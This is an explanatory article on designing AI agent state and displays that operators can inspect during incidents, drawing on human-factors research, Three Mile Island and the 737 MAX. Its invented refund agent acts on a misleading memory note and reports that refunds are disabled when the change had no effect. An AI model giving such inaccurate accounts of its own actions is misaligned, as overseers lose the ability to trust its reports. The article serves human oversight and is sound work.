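# Designing AI agent state that operators can inspect quickly during an incident

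## Situation awareness, transparency and the state of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, runs a tool such as a database query or a shell command, and reads the result. Its operator is the person responsible for it while it runs. An incident is a period in which the agent's behavior is harmful or unexplained and someone has to decide quickly what to do. How good that decision is depends partly on what the operator can see of the agent's state, meaning everything that determines what the agent does next. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, encountered the same problem decades ago in cockpits and nuclear control rooms, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

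Take an invented case. A company runs an agent that reconciles customer invoices. At two in the morning an alert pages the operator: the agent has issued 300 refunds in ten minutes, and nobody remembers asking for any. The operator could kill the process at once. But if the refunds correct a real double charge, stopping halfway may leave the accounts in a worse muddle, and if the agent has queued work in another system, killing it may not stop the refunds at all. Before choosing, the operator needs answers to roughly these questions:

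- What is the agent doing right now, and is it still acting?
- What has it already changed outside itself, and which of those changes can someone reverse?
- Who gave it this task, and in what words?
- What information is it acting on, and where did that information come from?
- What else can it reach with the permissions it holds?
- What will happen next if nobody intervenes?
- What breaks if the agent stops now?

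### What makes up an agent's state

The answers sit in different places, and often in different systems.

| Part | What it contains | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Standing directions from the developer, plus the current task | "Reconcile the March invoices and correct billing errors" |
| Context window | The text the model reads at each step: instructions, recent messages, tool results | A billing export that lists every March invoice twice |
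| Memory store | Information the agent saved earlier and retrieves in later steps or sessions | A note from last week: "duplicate invoices mean double charges" |
| Plan | The steps still ahead, as a task list or as text in the context | Refund every duplicate, then email the customers |
| Permissions | The tools, accounts and credentials open to the agent | Refunds up to $500 without approval; customer email |
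| Pending actions | Calls that have not finished and jobs the agent has scheduled | 1,800 refunds in the payment service's queue |
| Effects outside | Changes the agent has already made in other systems | 300 refunds, some of which have reached customers' banks |

Some of these parts can surprise an operator. A context window has a fixed size, and when a run outgrows it, the agent's software drops or condenses older text. An instruction that the operator can read in a configuration file may therefore no longer be in the context window. A memory store survives a restart, so a restarted agent may issue the same wrong refunds an hour later.

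The plan is the hardest part to display. Some agents keep a written task list, but others have no plan beyond what the model would generate next from its current context, so there is nothing to display and the operator has to predict the agent's next action. Even a complete copy of the state does not determine that action, because language models usually generate text with some randomness.

The table includes effects outside the agent, although they are not strictly part of it, because the agent reads them back through its tools and they persist after it stops. The model version and the program that runs the loop also shape behavior. They rarely change during a run, but an unannounced update could explain why an agent that behaved well yesterday is misbehaving today.

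### Logs, traces, transcripts and summaries

State concerns the present. For the past, an operator depends on records, and people use the names for them loosely.

A log is a list of timestamped events that a program writes as it runs, with little to connect one event to another. The payment service's log would contain 300 lines recording refunds, but not the reasons for them. A trace is a structured, time-ordered record of the agent's model calls, tool calls and results. It links each step to the step that led to it, so an operator can start from refund number 117 and go back to the model call that requested it, then to the memory note that the agent had just retrieved. A transcript is the full text of the run, including messages, tool calls and, if the software keeps it, the chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers). A summary is a shorter account that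 the agent, a second model or a person writes from the other records.

These sources differ in length and, at least as important, in origin. A transcript of 200,000 words would take about fourteen hours to read at 240 words a minute, so nobody will read it during an incident. The payment service wrote its log independently of the agent, whereas the chain of thought comes from the agent itself and may not fully explain what produced the action. A summary adds another layer of inference. For example, the agent's status line might read "correcting approved duplicates" when the billing export shows the duplicates but there is no evidence that anyone approved them.

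A source label would show the operator whether someone measured a displayed fact independently, the agent reported it, or a summarizer inferred it. A panel that prints all three kinds of fact in the same typeface can create false confidence, which is certainty about a system's state that the displayed evidence does not justify.

### Situation awareness

Situation awareness is the human factors term for an operator's grasp of what is going on. The engineer Mica Endsley defined it in 1988 in three levels. Perception is taking in the relevant facts, comprehension is understanding what they mean together, and projection is working out what comes next. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) applies these levels to soldiers who work alongside a robot vehicle.

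In the refund case, perception means seeing that 300 refunds have gone out and 1,800 more are waiting. Comprehension means understanding that a formatting fault made the billing export list each invoice twice, that the agent combined this with last week's note about double charges, and that the customers paid only once. Projection means predicting that at thirty refunds a minute the queue will empty in an hour, after which the agent will start emailing customers. An operator can know every fact at the level of perception and still mistake the refunds for legitimate corrections. The decision to stop the agent rests mostly on projection, because it concerns what the agent will do in the next hour.

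Boyce and colleagues describe two ways attention can fail. A person who works only from the goal downward may not notice a change in the environment. A person absorbed in individual elements may lose sight of the goal. For example, an operator convinced that the agent is fixing double charges will read each new refund as confirmation, and an operator who scrolls through tool calls one at a time may never think to ask about the queue.

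When an operator misses something, it also matters whether the available information could have revealed it. *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995) collects the papers of a conference held that year, including a commentary by Charles Billings of Ohio State University. Billings used a distinction that another speaker, Richard Pew, had drawn between ideal awareness (a perfect match with reality), attainable awareness (what a perfect observer could gather from the available information) and actual awareness. When experts consistently know less than they could have gathered, Billings blamed poor presentation or poor training. When even a perfect observer would have fallen short, the usual cause in complex systems is that the designer left the information out, either by oversight or to keep the operator from meddling.

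This division is practical for agents. If the software never recorded which memory note the agent retrieved, neither rearranging the dashboard nor training the operators will help.

### Freeze probes

Endsley measures situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. An experimenter freezes a simulation at a random moment and blanks the displays, and the operator answers questions about what was happening, what it meant and what was about to happen. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulator's data, or against an expert's judgment where the simulator has no answer. An answer counts as correct if it falls within a tolerance, such as ten miles an hour of the aircraft's real groundspeed. Blank answers count as wrong.

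Endsley's chapter in Garland and Endsley's volume also gives rules that keep people from preparing for the test. Freezes should come at unpredictable times, with none in the first three to five minutes and no two within a minute of each other. The questions should be a random sample from everything the operator needs to know. If people can guess the questions, they shift their attention to those items, and an apparent gain in awareness may then come from paying less attention to other things.

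Endsley tested whether freezing a simulation changes how people perform. Six former military fighter pilots flew 90 simulated missions. In a third of the missions they knew there would be no freeze, in a third they expected one that never came, and in a third they expected one and got it. Neither the number of enemy aircraft destroyed nor the number of own aircraft lost differed significantly between the conditions. This is reassuring, but six pilots is a small sample for establishing that there is no effect, and the pilots lost their own aircraft slightly more often when they expected a freeze that never came.

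In the same volume, Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø of Norway's Institutt for energiteknikk adapted the method to nuclear control rooms. They chose 35 plant parameters and asked how each had developed recently, how it currently compared with normal, and how it would develop over the next few minutes. That made 105 questions, with fixed answers such as "increase", "same" and "decrease". The format would transfer to agents with little change. For example, one could ask whether the number of systems an agent can write to has risen, fallen or stayed the same since the run began.

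One of Collier and Follesø's findings suggests that more live information does not always help. Their subjects had a graphical overview of alarms throughout, and a text list that the experimenters sometimes stopped from updating. Among the three more qualified subjects, awareness scores fell when the list started updating again. Collier and Follesø suspected that the two displays together supplied too much detail. They asked for confirmation, which a result from three people needs.

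A freeze probe tests what people remember, because the screens are dark when they answer. This is a limitation for on-call work, since an operator in a real incident can look again, and someone with an excellent display may remember less of what it shows. A fairer test of an agent display might leave the screen on and time how long people take to find the right answer.

Freezes also need a simulator. *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which Endsley co-wrote, gives this as a reason to look for alternatives and reports on one candidate, recording volunteers' brain activity during a complex task. With agents, a simpler method is to replay the trace of a past incident to a new operator, pausing it anywhere. Endsley mentions a 1993 study that did something similar with videotapes of a nuclear control room, but cautions that people who watch a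 situation passively may not have the same awareness as people working in it.

### Does "lost situation awareness" explain anything?

Some researchers think that the concept of situation awareness does more harm than good. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, accused their field of relying on commonsense notions that look like science. Their main example was complacency, the idea that automation makes people careless. They argued that such notions replace one label with another without breaking it down into things one can measure, that no observation could refute them, and that people apply them to situations outside their scope. Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015), in *Situation awareness*, explain how this criticism applies to situation awareness. People attribute an operator's error to lost situation awareness, then use the error as evidence that awareness was lost.

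Flach (1995) wrote in *Situation Awareness* that, as a description of a phenomenon, the concept invites research into how a system's design affects performance, but that as a cause it is "a simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer". Billings held much the same view, and told the 1995 conference that nobody should use such an abstraction to explain a human error.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens responded to Dekker and Hollnagel in 2008, citing a large body of experiments on situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behavior, physiology and people's own ratings, with support from computational models. They also argued that situation awareness is distinct from performance and that claims about it are falsifiable.

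The reply works for experiments. A freeze probe avoids the circularity because it scores awareness against the simulator's data before anyone knows how the trial will end. An operator can therefore score well and still fail, or score badly and succeed by luck. The reply is much weaker for accident reports. Nobody froze the incident to question the operator, so an investigator who writes "lost situation awareness" is usually inferring it from the bad outcome, which is the inference Dekker and Hollnagel criticize. In a review of the refund case, that phrase would add nothing. "The display did not show the payment queue" would be more useful, because someone can check the claim and fix the fault. Dekker and Hollnagel advised paying less attention to inferred states of mind and more to characteristics of performance, which here might mean how many minutes the operator took to find the queue.

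The argument resumed in 2015, when Dekker linked the term "situation awareness" to a culture of blaming individuals and Endsley denied that it implies blame. *Broken components versus broken systems* (Salmon, Walker and Stanton, 2015) accepts Dekker's criticism if one treats the person as a broken component, but argues that systems, not people, lose situation awareness. This view suits agent incidents rather well. The payment service holds the queue, the memory store holds the misleading note, somebody in finance knows the refund policy, and one person has to bring these together at two in the morning.

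### Two meanings of transparency

Designers can influence an operator's awareness only indirectly, by choosing what to show. Showing enough is usually called transparency, but the word has two nearly opposite meanings, which Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) distinguish in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*. Seeing-through transparency makes the technology unnoticeable, so that a person seems to act directly on the task. Engineers of computer networks and remotely operated machines use the word this way. Seeing-into transparency makes an automated system's goals, reasoning, activity and limits visible to the person overseeing it. Skraaning and colleagues prefer to call this second kind "apparency" to avoid confusion, but that term has not replaced "transparency".

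Seeing-through design is often the right choice. Electronic stability control in a car corrects a skid silently, and Skraaning and colleagues see little reason to show drivers how. An agent that quietly retries a failed network request is similarly pleasant to work with, until the retries themselves cause an incident. However, Skraaning and colleagues also expect that showing operators everything about advanced automation will almost certainly overload them.

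They also name two requirements for highly automated plants that agent designers tend to treat as one. Comprehensibility means that operators can understand and predict the automation while it is running, so that they rely on it to the right degree. Traceability means that after a failure, the plant's license holder and its regulator can establish how and why it happened and prevent a repeat. A full transcript works very well for tracing a failure but hardly helps an operator understand the agent during an incident. An accurate one-line status helps the operator but leaves out most of what an investigator needs, so an agent should keep both kinds of record.

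Skraaning and colleagues list three possible levels of operator understanding: full comprehension of the inner workings, minimal comprehension of automation that stays invisible, and, between them, "attainable" comprehension, in which operators get a simplified rationale for a system that remains opaque. Attainable comprehension is the realistic target for AI agents, because no operator can work out from a language model's parameters during an incident why it acted as it did. The rationale can still mislead, since an explanation that a model produces after the event may be clear and persuasive without describing what drove the behavior.

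### The SAT levels

The best-known scheme for deciding what to display is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen of the US Army Research Laboratory and colleagues published in 2014. It builds on Endsley's three levels. As Boyce and colleagues describe it, level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and plans. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind its choices, including what the environment permits and prevents. Level 3 covers its projected future state and how uncertain that projection is.

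Endsley's levels describe what a person knows. The SAT levels describe what a display shows, so an operator can look at a level 3 display and still get no further than perception, the first of Endsley's levels. Boyce and colleagues built three versions of a screen for monitoring their robot vehicle. The first showed the vehicle's current status, the second added the regions that would help or hinder it, and the third added projections and uncertainty. For the refund agent, level 1 would show the task, the refunds sent and the queue length. Level 2 would show the duplicate invoices and the memory note. Level 3 would show a projection of 1,800 further refunds within the hour, with a warning that nobody has confirmed the double charge.

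The model is a handy checklist, although its experimental record is mixed. It sorts information by content but not by origin, which is a gap for language-model agents. A robot's position comes from a sensor, whereas a language model's stated reason comes from the same model whose behavior is in question. A display that fills all three levels with the agent's own account could therefore be wrong at every level.

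### Accepting and rejecting what an agent reports

Researchers can measure whether a display helps people catch a wrong account, using terms from experiments on automated advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes a task in which a program recommends one of two uninhabited vehicles for a mission and the participant either follows the recommendation or picks the other vehicle. Accepting correct advice is a hit, and refusing incorrect advice is a correct rejection. Accepting incorrect advice is misuse, and refusing correct advice is disuse.

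An agent's report about itself works like advice in this sense. If the refund agent's status line reads "all refunds authorized", the operator can believe it or go and check. Sensitivity is how well the operator tells correct reports from incorrect ones. Agreement bias is the tendency to accept reports whether or not they are correct. An operator who accepts everything gets a perfect hit rate and never makes a correct rejection, and if three reports in four are true, that operator is right 75% of the time with no sensitivity at all. (Collier and Follesø use "hit" differently. In their control-room test it means reporting a plant parameter that really has drifted.)

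Separating sensitivity from agreement bias matters because overall accuracy can hide the failure that causes harm in an incident, which is operators accepting false reports. A clear, well-reasoned status panel may raise the hit rate by leading operators to accept more true reports, while they still accept false ones just as often.

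## Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX: displays that misled operators or told them nothing

For more than two hours on the morning of March 28, 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania believed that a valve was shut because a lamp on their panel suggested it was. The valve was open, and the reactor was losing cooling water through it. Nearly forty years later, the crews of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners struggled against an automatic function that had no indicator lamp. Investigators reconstructed these accidents almost second by second, so we can compare what the operators could see with what was happening.

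### The relief valve and its lamp

The Three Mile Island accident began 36 seconds after 4:00 a.m. with an ordinary fault, when the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor's coolant heated up and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let off the pressure, as intended, and eight seconds into the accident the reactor shut itself down. Five seconds later, the pressure was falling again and the valve should have closed, but it stuck open.

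The lamp for this valve showed only that the power holding the valve open had gone off, not that the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the operators relied on the lamp, concluded that the valve had closed, and did not heed other signs that it was still open. Closing the block valve, a backup in the same line, would have stopped the leak at any time.

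A second instrument then led the crew into a more damaging mistake. The operators used the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the cooling system's pressure, to judge how much water the whole system held. But the stuck valve was on top of the pressurizer. As pressure fell, steam bubbles formed in the reactor and pushed water up into the tank, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water.

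About two minutes in, emergency pumps started automatically, injecting about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators had learned never to let the system fill completely, because that makes its pressure hard to control. About two and a half minutes later, one of them, Edward Frederick, shut off one pump and throttled the other, which cut the flow to less than 100 gallons. The crew also began draining water from the system. According to the President's Commission, full injection would have prevented the damage to the core even with the valve stuck open.

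The level gauge was accurate throughout, but the operators misunderstood it because the rule they used to interpret it was wrong for a leak in that place.

### A hundred alarms and a wrong diagnosis

At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off within minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," said Craig Faust, one of the operators. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. Some key indicators were on the back of the panel, and several instruments went off scale.

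An unrelated fault also distracted the crew when they had little attention to spare. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator saw that the emergency feedwater pumps were running, but he didn't notice that two valves downstream were shut, so no water was reaching the steam generators. Each closed valve had a light. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why he missed the other. The crew found and opened the valves after eight minutes, and the delay had no significant effect on the outcome.

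Meanwhile, evidence of the leak kept arriving:

| Time | What the instruments showed | What the crew made of it |
|---|---|---|
| From about 4:01 | Pressurizer level rising while pressure fell | The system held too much water |
| First two hours | Heat in the drain pipe below the relief valve, up to 285°F | Heat left over from the valve's normal opening |
| 4:11 | High water in the sump of the reactor's containment building | Water of unknown origin; they later stopped the sump pumps |
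| 4:20 | More neutrons than normal inside the core | They did not recognize it as a sign of steam there |
| Soon after 5:00 | Violent shaking in the main coolant pumps | A danger to the pumps; they had shut off all four by 5:41 |

The drain pipe's temperature deserved the most weight, because it was an independent check on the valve. One emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. However, the plant had been running for some time with a slight leak from the relief valve or one near it. The leak made a high temperature easy to dismiss, because the shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered readings of about 200°F in normal operation.

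George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45. He had never seen high level with low pressure before, and the valve stayed open for another hour and a half. On a conference call shortly after 6:00, Leland Rogers of Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, asked whether the block valve was shut. The operators closed it at 6:22.

It is unclear whether his question prompted them. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it and that the crew could think of nothing else to try. They stopped the leak before they understood it. They did not restore full emergency injection for almost another hour, and by 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core's height may have been out of the water.

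The President's Commission criticized the control room, but it also called the operators' training deficient and found that the procedure for a stuck relief valve did not warn that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed the block valve. An earlier incident supports the criticism of training. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open on another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at the Davis-Besse plant. The pressurizer level rose as the pressure fell, and the operators there also interfered with the emergency injection. They closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was at only 9% power, so no serious harm followed. Operators in a different control room had made the same misreading, which suggests that what they had learned about pressurizer level mattered more than the layout of one panel. The manufacturer and the US nuclear regulator both investigated, but neither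 told other plants what operators should have done.

Babcock & Wilcox had installed a special data recorder at Three Mile Island for the plant's startup and never removed it. Its data proved very useful to investigators analyzing the accident, but the operators got nothing from it while the accident was happening.

### Commanded, reported and measured state

The lamp is the classic example of a display that presents an instruction as if it were its result. There are three kinds of state to distinguish. A commanded state is what a controller has instructed something to do. A reported state is the result that the component, or the software around it, returns. A measured state is what a separate instrument finds. The operators took the commanded state shown by the lamp for a measured one. They also had good evidence that the feedwater pumps were running, and assumed from it that water was arriving.

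The same gaps open up whenever an agent uses a tool. Suppose the operator of the invoice agent tells it to stop issuing refunds, and the agent tries to do so by setting the refund limit to zero in a configuration file:

- **Commanded:** the trace shows that the agent sent a tool call to edit the file.
- **Reported:** the tool returned "success".
- **Measured:** a separate program reads the file that the payment service uses and finds the limit still at $500.

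The tool may have edited a copy of the file in the agent's own workspace and correctly reported success for that copy. If the agent then writes "refunds are now disabled", its only evidence is the tool's reply, and an operator who believes it is in the same position as the crew who relied on the lamp. Even a correct edit to the right file may have no effect until the payment service reloads it, so the most useful check is whether new refunds have stopped.

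A measurement can be wrong too, and on the 737 MAX one wrong measurement was enough.

### What MCAS did and what pilots knew about it

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher on the wing, which made the nose more likely to pitch up too steeply. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the aircraft would still handle like the older models. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots call adjustments to the stabilizer "trim."

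MCAS acted only when a pilot was flying by hand, the wing flaps were retracted, and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) exceeded a threshold, according to the Indonesian accident investigators' *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (KNKT, 2019). The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only the one on the side of whichever flight control computer was active for that flight.

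A pilot could stop MCAS with the trim switches on the control column, but after five seconds it would trim nose-down again if the sensor still gave a high reading. Pulling back on the column normally cut off nose-down trim, but it did not interrupt MCAS because Boeing had changed that safeguard to let it work. The remaining defense was a pair of cutout switches that removed power from the trim motor.

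None of this was in the flight crew manuals or the training at the time of the first crash. Skraaning and colleagues treat MCAS as a deliberate case of "seeing-through" design, in which Boeing meant the automation to run unnoticed because it wrongly presumed that the function was fail-safe. They cite emails asking to remove MCAS from the manual and the training material, and the US regulator's approval of the removal. They also quote a warning in Boeing meeting minutes that emphasizing MCAS as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They say designers may also have wanted to avoid burdening pilots with indications about systems they would never have to operate, but they call this motive poorly documented.

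Boeing at one point considered a light for MCAS failures, which it later combined with the failure light of a related trim system. The light would have shown when MCAS failed, not when it activated. In the first crash, MCAS was responding as designed to a wrong input value, so such a light might well have stayed dark.

### Lion Air Flight 610

Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta at about 6:20 a.m. on October 29, 2018, with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 21° higher than the right one. As the nose lifted, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of an approaching stall. Within 40 seconds the displays also showed that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

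The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude, a sensible way to settle which display was right. But the altitude on the controller's radar screen came from the aircraft's own transponder, so the answer was not an independent measurement. (An operator who checks an agent's claim against a dashboard that the agent itself updates would have the same problem.)

At 6:22:33, as the flaps finished retracting, automatic trim pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew extended the flaps again, which prevented MCAS from activating. Nothing in the cockpit showed them that the automatic trim depended on the flap position. When the flaps came up again at 6:25:27, MCAS resumed. KNKT lists 21 activations over the next five minutes or so, and the crew countered every one with nose-up trim.

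The first officer spent much of that time on a checklist. At 6:21:37 the captain had asked for the first steps of the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and the first officer began reading it at 6:25:17. The procedure could not have helped them much, because one step requires a stable, trimmed aircraft for comparing the airspeed displays, and MCAS kept putting the aircraft out of trim. The displays also differed by only about 15 knots, below the procedure's 20-knot threshold for an unreliable reading.

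At 6:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take control, without mentioning how much nose-up trim he had been using. The first officer applied nose-up trim too briefly, and in under 50 seconds the trim setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3. By 6:31:46 the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute, and all 189 people aboard died when it crashed.

The pilots could always see the effect of MCAS, because wheels beside them turned whenever the stabilizer moved and a gauge showed its position. The cockpit did not show why it was moving. Christopher Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, counts a clear view of the raw data that automation is processing as part of transparency, but on this aircraft the pilots could see neither the angle of attack nor the disagreement between the sensors. Their warnings suggested an approaching stall,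 although the aircraft was fairly level and flying fast.

### The missing alert and the flight before

Boeing intended every 737 MAX to show the message "AOA DISAGREE" when the readings from its two angle-of-attack sensors differed by 10° or more for ten seconds. The delivered software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which about 20% of airlines had chosen, Lion Air not among them. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled a correction for 2020.

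It is unclear whether the message would have saved Flight 610. KNKT argues that its absence denied the pilots valid information and significantly reduced their awareness. Boeing replied that the message was supplementary, and the procedure for it required no action from pilots. The crew would have had one more correct message among many, with no mention of MCAS.

The message might have been more useful on the ground the night before, after the same aircraft had flown from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same fault. The captain of that flight handed control to his first officer, then compared the instruments and decided that his own were wrong. When a third pilot riding in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving, the captain used the cutout switches. He later turned the trim motor back on, but the nose dropped and he switched it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the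 flight to Jakarta. They could do this without knowing that MCAS existed because they recognized which part of the aircraft was moving and could disconnect it.

The captain's written report then left out most of what the crew had learned. It listed the airspeed disagreement, the altitude disagreement and a warning light for the system that gives the controls their feel, all of which the displays had named. It did not mention the shaking column, the runaway trim or the use of the cutout switches, which were back in their normal position after landing. The engineer in Jakarta therefore followed a troubleshooting task for altitude disagreement, which did not call for measuring the sensor's angle. KNKT concluded that the captain would most likely have written down "AOA DISAGREE" if he had seen it, and that the matching maintenance task would have revealed the sensor's fault. Agents that run across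 several shifts carry the same risk, since the next operator may receive the alert titles but not the one action that brought the agent under control.

Engineers had fitted the sensor in Denpasar as a replacement. A proper installation test should have revealed the misalignment, and the photographs offered as proof of a successful test came from another aircraft. The first officer's training records noted trouble with handling the aircraft, and he had misidentified checklists before. The trade publication AIN (2019) reported that investigators named nine contributing factors across design, regulatory oversight, crew coordination and maintenance. A better display could have affected several of these factors, but it would not have corrected the sensor's alignment.

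The second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on March 10, 2019, killed all 157 people aboard after the crew reported a "flight control problem" shortly after takeoff, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. As in the first crash, a false angle-of-attack reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, concluded that something, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off the sensor. It also called an Ethiopian finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent information to all 737 MAX operators four months before the crash. According to AIN's *NTSB Cites Major Gaps in Ethiopian Final Report on Max Crash* (2022), US authorities also objected that the Ethiopian report gave too little consideration to the crew's performance. Ignorance of MCAS therefore explains less of the second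 crash than of the first. Still, information sent to an airline is a weak substitute for a cockpit indication when MCAS acts.

### Would showing more have helped?

More information would hardly have helped the operators at Three Mile Island. They already had more signals than they could use, including several that contradicted the lamp. In Billings's terms, their attainable awareness was well above their actual awareness. The obvious repair would have been to connect the existing lamp to a sensor on the valve, without adding anything to the panel. Grouping the readings for pressure, drain-pipe temperature and sump level might also have made the leak easier to recognize. The accident alone is not enough evidence for this, and simulator experiments are a better way to compare displays.

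The 737 MAX displays did need more information, because the Lion Air pilots could not have discovered by paying closer attention that software they had never heard of was responding to one bad sensor. A short message such as "automatic nose-down trim, left sensor, sensors disagree" would have shown them the action, its input and a reason to doubt that input. I wrote this example from the accident record, and nobody tested it on these crews.

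 Pilots would also have needed to know what to do about it, which here meant using the cutout switches.

In both successful interventions, the crew acted before fully diagnosing the problem. The Denpasar crew stopped the stabilizer without knowing about MCAS, and the Three Mile Island crew closed the block valve while still misreading the reactor. An operator with only minutes to act may therefore get more from a display that shows which part of the system is acting and how to disconnect it than from an explanation of why. Disconnecting that part is not always enough, since the Three Mile Island crew stopped the leak but then left the core short of water for most of another hour.

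Boeing's fix changed how MCAS behaves more than what the display shows. Boeing said the revised MCAS acts only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never trims so far that pilots cannot override it with the control column. The equivalent for the invoice agent would be a rule in the payment service that prevents the agent from reissuing a refund without approval after an operator has cancelled it. The operator would then have time to find the misleading memory note without having to cancel the same refund 21 times.

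## Simulator experiments with nuclear crews, ship navigators and army pilots

Researchers have tested licensed nuclear operators, ship navigators and army pilots in simulators, presenting the same fault on two different screens and scoring what the professionals noticed and did. Displays that showed what simple automatic devices were doing seem to have helped nuclear crews. The evidence is less favorable for displays of automation that ran a whole procedure, which is closer to what an AI agent does.

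### Simple automatic devices in a nuclear plant

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operating crews in full-scope simulators, which reproduce a whole plant and its control room. In Experiments 1 and 2, the transparent displays showed the small automatic devices that act on individual parts of the plant. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) defines five types of these devices, roughly as in the middle column below. The right-hand column gives an approximate equivalent of each in the software around the invoice agent.

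| Device | What it does in a plant | Equivalent around the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock | Prevents an action in a safety-critical situation | A rule that blocks refunds on disputed accounts |
| Controller | Regulates a quantity such as temperature or pressure | Software that adjusts how fast refunds go out |
| Limitation | Keeps a value within its operating range | The $500 limit on refunds without approval |
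| Protection | Keeps a value from crossing a safety-critical threshold | An automatic shutdown at a set total of refunds |
| Automatic program | Switches a group of components on or off in a fixed sequence | A nightly job that exports the invoices and starts the agent |

Devices like these can confuse an operator because they act without notice. If an interlock blocks a command to open a valve, the valve looks broken unless the display shows the interlock. Likewise, an operator who watches an agent repeat the same failed refund may suspect the model when the cause is a spending limit.

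Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that making these devices visible appeared to improve the crews' performance. Older results from the Halden Reactor Project, an international research program in Norway, suggest that the benefit depends on the details of the display. *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Britt, Skjerve and colleagues, 2002) describes two closely related experiments in which licensed operators had to handle malfunctions of the automation. One interface showed the automation's activity explicitly, with graphical and verbal feedback, while the other left operators to infer it. The explicit interface had no clear effect on how well the operators and the automation performed together in the first experiment, although the results pointed to specific changes that the interface needed, and it had a clear effect in the second.

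These may be Experiments 1 and 2 in an earlier analysis. If so, the support from Experiment 1 is weaker than it seems. Even if they are separate, one failure with one version of a display is poor evidence against the idea behind it.

### Automation that ran the start-up procedure

In Experiment 3, automation took over the plant's operating procedures, and dedicated displays showed crews what it was doing. Skraaning and Jamieson failed to replicate the benefit they had found for simple devices. They advised developers not to assume that transparency works equally well for what they call agent-oriented automation.

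*Visualisering og grensesnitt* (Johnsen, 2011) reproduces Jamieson's slides from a meeting in Oslo, which describe what is almost certainly the same automation. The researchers called it an agent, though it followed fixed procedures and had no language model. It was designed to bring a reactor from a cold start to 50% power. One display divided the start-up procedure into sectors to show operators its progress. They could also use this display to switch the automation between manual and automatic. Another display showed the automation's status, its planned activities, the steps of its current action and any alarms. When something went wrong, such as a fault in the seal steam, the automation paused and held the plant steady until an operator fixed the problem and pressed "Continue".

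The operators liked the displays, which they said gave a good overview and helped them predict what would happen, and their trust in the automation rose. Yet overall task performance was no different with the automation than without it, and crews using it were worse at detecting problems. This comparison tested the automation as a whole, so the displays may not have caused the poorer detection. Skraaning and colleagues nevertheless later cited a 2009 experiment from this series as a demonstration that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their core tasks.

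Higher trust is an improvement only if the automation is reliable enough to justify it. When trust rises but performance does not, a designer should at least suspect that operators trust the automation too much.

The operators' main complaint was that they could not tell what the automation's strategy was while it was paused. Operators need to know this because they have to decide whether to let the automation resume. Suppose the payment service rejects a batch of refunds and the invoice agent pauses. If the status line only reads "paused, waiting for operator", the operator can't tell whether "Continue" means retrying that batch, skipping it, or sending all 1,800 refunds in the queue.

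### Why the start-up displays may have failed

Skraaning and Jamieson emphasize the kind of automation as the explanation. An interlock is either blocking a command or not, and a symbol can show which. Automation that runs a start-up has a goal, a plan and ways of handling problems, so there is more to display and for the crew to interpret.

But a benefit from transparency would have been harder to detect in Experiment 3 because the experiment also varied other things. Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 slides on the 2009 experiment list the number of plant units a crew had to run, the overview displays, and the complexity of the scenarios. The crews were also unfamiliar with automation that actively controlled a whole plant, and might have used the displays better after a month of practice.

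The location of the information could also matter. The start-up automation had its own screens, so crews had to look away from the plant to follow it. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed earlier experiments and found that results varied with how far designers had integrated such information into the main displays. This explanation fits the report that transparency distracted crews from their core tasks.

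Some evidence suggests that the automation did not leave crews too detached from the plant for any display to help. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the 2009 data for moments when operators had lost track of events. They combined measures of situation awareness and performance with video, simulator logs, interviews and the judgment of an expert who pressed a button when a crew seemed lost. They found 17 probable cases, examined each one, and concluded that the loss of performance they had expected was absent.

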